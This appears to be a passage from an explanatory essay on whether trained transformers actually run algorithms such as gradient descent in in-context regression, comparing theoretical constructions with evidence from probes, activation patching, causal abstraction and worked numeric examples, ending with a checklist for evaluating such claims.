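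Constructions are also cited as explanations because researchers often publish proofs and experiments together, which is a good habit in itself. Akyürek and colleagues offer "three sources of evidence" for the hypothesis that in-context learners implement standard algorithms: proofs, then a comparison of outputs, then probes. This order encourages readers to treat the experiments as confirming the construction, but the experiments mostly show agreement between outputs, which any accurate method would produce.

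The confusion is easy to miss because the verb "implement" can mean different things. In their conclusion, Akyürek and colleagues write that transformers are "capable in theory of implementing" several regression algorithms and that they "empirically implement this range of algorithms". The first phrase refers to hand-set weights, and the second to agreement between the outputs of trained transformers and those of the algorithms. Neither phrase means that a trained network carries out the algorithm's steps, which is how most people would understand "implement".

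A one-line citation is too short to include the qualifications that Akyürek and colleagues make. They follow the vision scientist David Marr in distinguishing what a system computes from the procedure it uses. They place their comparison of outputs at the first of these levels and address the second only with their probes, which they call preliminary.

The verb "can" is more confusing when its subject is a trained network. According to *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026), earlier work showed that "trained linear Transformers can implement preconditioned gradient descent". For an architecture, "can" means that some choice of weights implements the algorithm. But a trained network's weights are fixed, so on a given prompt it either carries out the algorithm or doesn't.

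Finally, gradient descent is an attractive answer because machine-learning researchers know it better than any other algorithm, so it explains a puzzling ability in terms they already understand. *Mechanistic?* (2024), an essay on the word in its title, cites psychological studies in which people preferred explanations that contained causal mechanisms. A construction provides one in full detail. Familiarity also affects which algorithms researchers consider. A researcher who compares a network only with textbook methods will find that one of them fits best, however poor the fit. Von Oswald and colleagues needed a method that wasn't in textbooks, which they called GD++, to describe their deeper networks.

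### How-possibly and how-actually

Philosophers of science distinguish explaining how an event could have happened from explaining why it had to happen, and that distinction applies here. William Dray, a philosopher of history, pointed out in 1957 that some explanations are only of the first kind, removing a reason for thinking the event impossible.

The philosopher of neuroscience Craver (2006) applies a related distinction to models of mechanisms in *When mechanistic models explain*. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that would produce the behaviour if they existed and were organised correctly. A how-actually model describes those that do produce it. How-plausibly models fall in between and are consistent with what researchers know about the parts. One of Craver's examples is a pair of sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can simulate human multiplication. Sliding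 one along the other adds logarithms and so multiplies numbers, but most people don't multiply that way.

His main example is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. They described the flow of sodium ions through the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre by

$$I_{\text{Na}} = G_{\text{Na}}\, m^3 h\, (V - V_{\text{Na}}) ,$$

where $G_{\text{Na}}$ is the greatest possible conductance, the last factor is the driving voltage, and $m$ and $h$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that change with voltage and time. The expression $m^3 h$ suggests a mechanism. Three particles, each in position with probability $m$, open a path for the ions, and a fourth leaves it unblocked with probability $h$. With $m = 0.5$ and $h = 0.8$, a tenth of the paths would be open.

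Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse fitted the data very well and helped to win them a Nobel Prize. Yet they insisted that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively had in mind. They had used two variables because this made the curves easier to fit, and they thought very different equations would probably have done as well. To explain the nerve impulse, researchers still had to rule out rival mechanisms by experiment and isolate the proteins that let the ions through. According to Craver, prominent scientists at meetings between 1965 and 1973 asked anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. A similar declaration would be useful when a paper says that a transformer "implements" an algorithm.

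Constructions are in a better position than the particles were, because a trained transformer certainly has attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and only the weights are conjectured. A construction can therefore count as a how-plausibly account of a particular network if it fits that network's depth, width and type of attention. The ridge regression construction of Akyürek and colleagues needs too many layers to fit their own 16-layer network on long prompts, although it remains a how-possibly account of a deeper one. Von Oswald and colleagues have a how-actually account of the single linear layer, because its trained weights matched the hand-set ones.

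The same distinction appears in definitions of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. *Mechanistic?* reports a narrow definition that requires an explanation to trace a complete causal path from input to output through the network's internal representations. A construction provides such a path, but for a network that nobody trained. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also requires explanations to be falsifiable and to consist of real entities. Measuring a trained network can't falsify an existence theorem, but it can falsify the claim that the network uses the theorem's weights, which is the claim that would explain how the network works.

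### What a construction is good for

Dray's kind of explanation is valuable when there is reason to think something impossible. For example, Sun and colleagues prove that on nonlinear functions, no network made only of linear attention layers, however deep and whether trained or not, can have a lower average error than the best linear predictor. For their random quadratic functions in five dimensions, that predictor has an average squared error of 20, compared with 31 for always predicting zero. They then construct a block in which a feed-forward layer multiplies pairs of inputs before the attention layer takes its gradient step, and its error goes to zero as the number of examples grows. The construction alone would show only that this design works. Together with the impossibility proof, it shows that linear attention needs another component and that one feed-forward layer is enough.

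Constructions also show what network size is sufficient. As Akyürek and colleagues point out, earlier theorems showed that transformers can approximate very general classes of functions, but those theorems generally required extreme precision, very deep networks or an external memory. Their own constructions need only modest depth and width.

A third use of constructions is to supply a precise hypothesis. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) distinguishes two ways of looking for an algorithm inside a network. Researchers can find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it, or they can start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for its intermediate states. The second approach needs a fully specified candidate, which a construction provides. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of constructions, recommends its recipes as "a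 starting point for experiment design" in interpretability. At best, a construction predicts the weights themselves, as in the single linear layer.

How much does a construction support the claim that a trained network runs an algorithm? Let $H$ be that claim, and let $E$ be the statement that a network of the same size and type has weights that run the algorithm. $H$ can't be true unless $E$ is, so proving $E$ changes the probability of $H$ to

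$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)}{P(E)} .$$

Someone who gave $H$ a probability of 20% should raise it to 22% on learning that $E$ is true if they were already 90% sure of $E$, and to 40% if they were only 50% sure. So a construction does support $H$, most strongly when the existence of suitable weights was in serious doubt. But a construction for a rival algorithm raises the rival's probability in the same way, and ridge regression, Newton's iteration and GD++ all have constructions. Constructions don't help to choose between candidates once every candidate has one.

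It is therefore reasonable to cite a construction as partial support for a claim about mechanism if it fits the size and type of the trained network and the citation names separate evidence about what that network does. For Newton's iteration, one could write that a transformer with $k+8$ layers can run $k$ iterations, and that predictions read from successive layers of a trained network improve at a rate typical of second-order methods. Unlike "transformers implement Newton's method", this wording lets readers tell which claim was proved.

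## What evidence would show that a trained transformer runs a given algorithm?

Suppose someone claims that a trained transformer answers regression prompts by taking two steps of gradient descent. Testing this claim requires measuring the trained network, and some kinds of measurement provide much stronger evidence than others. The table lists five kinds of evidence roughly in order of strength.

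| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs match on ordinary prompts | The network and the algorithm give similar answers there | Every other algorithm with similar answers |
| Outputs match on prompts where rivals disagree | The rivals tested are wrong | Untested rivals, and other routes to the same answers |
| Weights match | The network carries out the same steps on every prompt | Usually whether the match is complete |
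| A probe can read intermediate quantities | The information is present | Whether later layers use it |
| Changing those quantities changes the output as predicted | Later layers use them in the way the algorithm would | Whether the change put the network in an unnatural state |

There are two exceptions to this order. First, a complete match of the weights would settle the question, because the weights determine every step and every output. Von Oswald and colleagues came close to such a match with a single linear layer, but in a deep network many different weights can compute the same thing, so a mismatch is only weak evidence against the algorithm. Second, a probe alone can be weaker evidence than a good comparison of outputs, because an untrained network sometimes passes the same test.

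### Prompts that separate rival algorithms

On dataset A, with $x_1 = (1,0)$, $y_1 = 2$, $x_2 = (0,1)$ and $y_2 = -1$, two gradient steps of size 1 give the weights $(1.5, -0.75)$. Ridge regression with a penalty that adds 1/3 to the diagonal of $X^\top X$ gives the same weights, so dataset A can't distinguish the two methods. If the second example is changed to $x_2 = (1,1)$ with $y_2 = 1$ (dataset B), the two gradient steps predict 1.25 for the query $(1,0)$ and ridge regression predicts 1.42.

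A researcher can use a computer to search for prompts whose examples make two candidates differ most. The tests with rotated inputs and enlarged targets worked similarly, because some candidates made a definite prediction about them. A researcher can also search for prompts that spoil the transformer's predictions. If the transformer and least squares computed the same function, a prompt that spoiled one prediction would spoil the other too. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* cites research from 2024 in which such attacks on in-context linear regression transferred poorly between transformers and classical algorithms. They also transferred poorly between transformers trained from different random seeds, so a result about one trained network may not hold for another.

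Several procedures compute the same ridge prediction, so even if a transformer matched that prediction on every prompt, we would have to look inside the network to tell which procedure it runs.

### A worked intervention

On dataset A, the first gradient step gives the weights $(1, -0.5)$ and the second gives $(1.5, -0.75)$, so the prediction for the query $(1,0)$ is 1.5. Suppose a probe can read $(1, -0.5)$ from a middle layer of a trained network. To find out whether later layers use these weights, we can replace them with $(3, 0)$ and leave the examples unchanged. If the later layers take a gradient step from the stored weights, they compute

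$$(3,0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ (3-2)\,(1,0) + (0+1)\,(0,1) \big] = (2.5, -0.5) ,$$

and the prediction should move to 2.5. If the network stores the weights without using them, the prediction stays at 1.5. More generally, replacing the first weight with $a$ should give a prediction of $a/2 + 1$, so several replacements can test a whole line instead of one point.

In practice, researchers usually take the replacement from another prompt, a method called activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with three runs on two prompts. The first run records the activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The second uses "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The third repeats the second but replaces one activation with its value from the first. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation is enough to change the answer in this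 context. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that patching has an advantage over adding noise because the changed component only takes values that some real input would produce.

For the regression example, a suitable donor prompt has the same inputs but targets 6 and 0. The first gradient step on this prompt gives $(3,0)$, and the final prediction is 4.5. Patching can have several outcomes.

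| What happens after the patch | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Later layers ignore the patched weights | 1.5 |
| Later layers take one gradient step from them | 2.5 |
| Later layers apply them directly to the query | 3 |
| The patch has copied everything from the donor, including its targets | 4.5 |

Many studies measure success by how far the patched output moves towards the donor's:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\hat{y}_{\text{patched}} - \hat{y}_{\text{original}}}{\hat{y}_{\text{donor}} - \hat{y}_{\text{original}}} .$$

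The gradient-descent hypothesis predicts a recovery of one third here. A recovery of 100% would count against the hypothesis, or mean that the patch had changed too much.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran into the second problem in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*. TabPFN-2.5, a transformer trained on synthetic tables, predicts new rows of a table from the rows in its prompt. On data with the target $y = ab + c$, copying a layer's whole residual stream from one run to another gave about 100% recovery at every layer. This had to happen because the later layers receive only the residual stream, but they interpret it as a sign that information is widely distributed.

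Switching off single attention heads was more informative. One head in the first layer mattered about five times as much as any other head in the model. Another first-layer head attended just as narrowly, but removing it had almost no effect, so its attention pattern alone would have been misleading.

An intervention also has to match how the construction it tests stores its intermediate results. After one layer on dataset A, the von Oswald construction stores the residuals 1 and −0.5 and, at the query, the number −1, but no weight vector. To simulate setting the weights to $(3,0)$, an intervention has to change these three numbers to −1, −1 and −3, which again gives a prediction of 2.5. Changing only the number at the query to −3 gives 3.5, so an incomplete intervention could make a network that runs gradient descent appear not to.

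The effect of a replacement is also harder to detect in a deep network, because later steps of gradient descent shrink errors introduced earlier. On dataset A, each further step halves the effect. With eight steps still to go, changing the first weight from 1 to 3 would move the final prediction by only 0.008, even though every later layer used the changed weight. Unless the intervention comes near the end, a prediction that hardly moves is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use the weights.

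A better test uses a direction that the examples don't cover. If the only example is $x_1 = (1,0)$, gradient descent never changes the second weight. Setting that weight to 0.5 should then give a prediction of 0.5 for the query $(0,1)$, however many steps remain.

### Decodable quantities that the output does not use

Akyürek and colleagues could read least-squares weights from a trained network's activations, but did not test the effect of changing those activations. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) ran similar probes on an earlier version of TabPFN. They fitted the model to many datasets with different coefficients and trained one probe on the activations from all of them. The probe did poorly unless they merged the datasets into one and added a variable that indicated which coefficients applied.

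They infer that the successful probe probably recognised each dataset's signature instead of decoding its coefficients. However, they take the success of probes for $ab$ on the task $ab + c$ as strong evidence that the model computes the expression in stages. Supporting that conclusion requires an intervention, because a network can encode the product without using it to compute the answer.

A study from May 2026 found a clear case of this. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to extract one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number $N$ below 1,000, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, the answer is

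$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B .$$

For example, 255 in base 16 has the digits 15 and 15, since $255 = 15 \cdot 16 + 15$. The formula suggests an algorithm that computes $B^D$, divides $N$ by it, rounds down, and takes the remainder after division by $B$.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from different seeds. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases held out from training, and two made no mistakes. Linear probes found every quantity in the formula. At the token that holds the digit position, they recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient $N/B^D$, rounded or not, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. They recovered the final answer with an $R^2$ of 0.94 in a late layer, at one of the positions where the network writes its output.

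Simple correlations with the input do not explain these scores, because linear regression on $N$, $B$ and $D$ themselves reached only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotient. But the same probes worked on untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training. For the quotient at the digit-position token, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. A high probe score can therefore come partly from the architecture and the input encoding.

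The next experiments tested what the output positions read from the digit-position token. Blocking their attention to it in the last six layers left accuracy at 99.75%. Blocking it in every layer except the first reduced accuracy to 35%, about as low as blocking it in all layers. The output therefore depended mostly on what these positions read in the early layers, but probes recovered the quotient best in later layers.

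Darade and Thorat used patching to test what this route carried. In every layer, they replaced the keys and values that the output positions received from the digit-position token with those from a donor prompt. Each donor differed from the original in only one of the three inputs. If the route carried the quotient, changing any of them should have affected the answer. With $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the quotient is about 15.9 and the answer is 15. A donor with $N = 100$ has a quotient of 6.25, so patching from it should change the answer to 6.

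| Donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The number $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| The base $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| The digit position $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The digit position was the only information carried by the tested route that affected the answer. The last row also makes it unlikely that the network used a backup copy of the quotient from elsewhere, because a backup would still have contained the original digit position.

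A search for a small set of attention routes that could do the task alone gave consistent results. With about a fifth of the candidate connections, the networks still reached 93.4% accuracy, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly reached the output positions separately. Darade and Thorat did not work out how those positions combine the three inputs, so the network may still do something like the formula there. They do rule out that it computes the quotient at the digit-position token and sends it on.

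### A map from any network to any algorithm

Intervening on a stored weight vector requires a rule for finding it in the activations. The theory of causal abstraction formalizes this rule as a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Under such a map, the algorithm describes the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change in the network.

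Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this condition rules out almost nothing if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Their theorem covers any algorithm and any network that gives the right answers, under some further assumptions. Each layer must preserve all the information about the input, and every possible answer must be reachable from some state of each layer. The set of possible inputs must be countable, and the network must have enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's variables.

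In the proof, a layer's activations still identify the input, so a complicated map can compute any variable from them. Every answer can also be produced by some activation, so the map can convert a change to that variable into an activation that produces the required answer. In the worked example, such a map could convert "set the weights to $(3,0)$" into an activation that makes the network output 2.5, even if the network contains no weight vector.

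Sutter and colleagues confirmed in experiments that this problem occurs in practice, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". With a flexible map, interventions on language models with random weights matched a simple algorithm for the task 100% of the time. They also found close matches in two small trained models that could not do the task.

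Like the constructions, the theorem is an existence proof, so a search may not find the map from limited data, and the map may not work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on some names and tested it on others, it failed. They suggest restricting the map to linear functions when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. A regression study could also fit its map on some prompts and test it on prompts with different weights and inputs, using an untrained network as a control.

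### Interventions that succeed through unnatural computation

A simple map does not remove every difficulty. An intervention can push a network into a state that no real prompt produces, and the right answer may then come from parts of the network that are normally inactive. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this by planting such parts in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. In the simplest version, a planted unit has the output

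$$\max(u^\top x - b,\; 0) ,$$

where $x$ is the vector entering a feed-forward block and $b$ is larger than $u^\top x$ on every benchmark prompt. If the largest ordinary value is 3 and $b$ is 3.1, the unit stays silent on all prompts. An intervention that raises the value to 5 makes it output 1.9. By switching the planted units off again, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions depended on them.

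Distributed alignment search trains a direction in the activations until patching along it gives the predicted answers. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the method's successes came mainly from planted units when the planted pathway was one of the three more visible kinds. These units provided an easier way to produce the answer than the model's own mechanism. High accuracy under a trained intervention is therefore not enough to show how the unmodified network works.

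Rejecting interventions that move the activations far from ordinary ones did not reliably screen out misleading successes on the same task. Two common measures of distance did worse than guessing at identifying them, because the misleading successes tended to be closer to ordinary activations than the genuine ones. A better check was to keep all later units within their usual ranges and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well in most cases but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

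It is unclear how often the problem arises in unmodified networks. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on later units outside their usual ranges. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when they excluded the most natural directions from the search. But their check would have missed nearly all cases in which each unit stayed within its usual range and only the combination of values was unusual.

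The donor in the worked example could also cause this problem, because its weights, $(6,0)$, are far outside the usual range for a network trained on true weights from a standard normal distribution. A donor with targets of 1 and 1 would be more ordinary. Its first gradient step gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, so patching should change the prediction from 1.5 to 1.25, whereas copying everything from the donor would give 0.75. Even with this donor, the donor's weights may not fit the rest of the original prompt's activations, a risk that Zhao lists among the weaknesses of patching.

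No single intervention is decisive. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) explains that patching can overstate what a network uses, while ablation, which switches a part off, can understate it. Zhao recommends looking for a pattern in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler circuit preserves it, and the effects carry over to new examples.

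### Two stronger cases

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) came close to meeting this standard with two-layer transformers that predict the next state of a Markov chain, which moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The training data came from a fixed set of $K$ chains, each with ten states.

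A network can learn this task in two main ways. It can estimate the probabilities from the sequence in the prompt, which works for any chain, or it can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use probabilities stored in its weights. Either method can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, so there are four candidate algorithms. Gibson and colleagues compared the network's predictions with those of the best possible predictor of each kind, on both training chains and new ones. Each of the four matched the network at some stage of training for some value of $K$.

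They then traced the connections that each method needed by replacing one connection at a time with its average value. In the networks that had memorised the chains, the second attention layer appeared to summarise which chain the sequence came from. To test this, they took a sequence from one chain and patched in the summary from another, and the network then predicted with the other chain's probabilities. This is stronger evidence than a successful trained intervention would be, because the patch was an activation from a real sequence and nobody had optimised it to give the right answer.

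Gibson and colleagues also tested an explanation of why training leads to one method or the other. With fewer than about 94 chains the network went straight to memorising, and with more it first learned the general method. They proposed that the two circuits compete, and whichever improves first suppresses the other. The threshold rose in both of their tests, as competition predicts. It roughly doubled when they slowed learning in the general circuit, and rose about tenfold when they made memorising easier by telling the network which chain it was seeing.

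*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studies a four-layer transformer that completes multiplication facts such as "$ab = c$". The symbols stand for elements of small algebraic groups, and their meanings change from one sequence to the next. Several methods can give the right answer on an ordinary sequence, so Todd and colleagues built five datasets that each allowed only certain methods. The network did very well on four but reached only about 60% accuracy on the fifth, which required chaining facts together, so it had at most partly learned to chain.

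One of the successful methods works by elimination. In a group of three elements, if $aa = b$ and $ac = a$, then $ab$ must be $c$, because multiplying $a$ by different elements gives different results. A network that does this must track which symbols belong to the group and which ones earlier facts rule out. Todd and colleagues looked for a 16-dimensional subspace of the activations that held the group's symbols. When they copied its contents from one sequence into another, 99.8% of the time the network gave the answer predicted by combining the first sequence's group with the second's exclusions.

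That 16-dimensional map was trained to produce exactly this result, so Liu and Chen's warning applies to it. The evidence about copying is more direct. Patching a single attention head from a sequence that contained the answer into one where copying was impossible raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. When Todd and colleagues inserted a false fact, the head promoted the false answer too, as a copying mechanism should.

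### A checklist for regression claims

Before accepting that a trained transformer runs a particular regression algorithm, a reader could check five things.

1. Does the claim have a stated scope? It should name the architecture, the training data, the range of test prompts and the accuracy of the match. "Takes gradient steps on noiseless prompts like those in training" is a claim that someone can test.

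2. Did the researchers test serious rivals? These should include methods run for several steps and methods tuned to the training data. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* explains that most studies have considered gradient descent because multiplication, attention's basic operation, suits it. That is a good reason to build a construction, but not to leave out other candidates when testing a trained network.

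3. Are there random and untrained baselines? Probes and trained interventions should do clearly worse on an untrained network. Removing a direction that a probe has found should also do more than removing a random one, a comparison made in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026).

4. Does the result hold for several seeds? Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks near the threshold that differed only in their seeds. Some soon learned the general method and others never did. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) sets a good example by training 45 small networks and including all of them in every analysis.

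5. Did the researchers fix their predictions in advance? For the worked intervention, that means writing down 1.25, the acceptable error and the results that would count against gradient descent before running the patched network.
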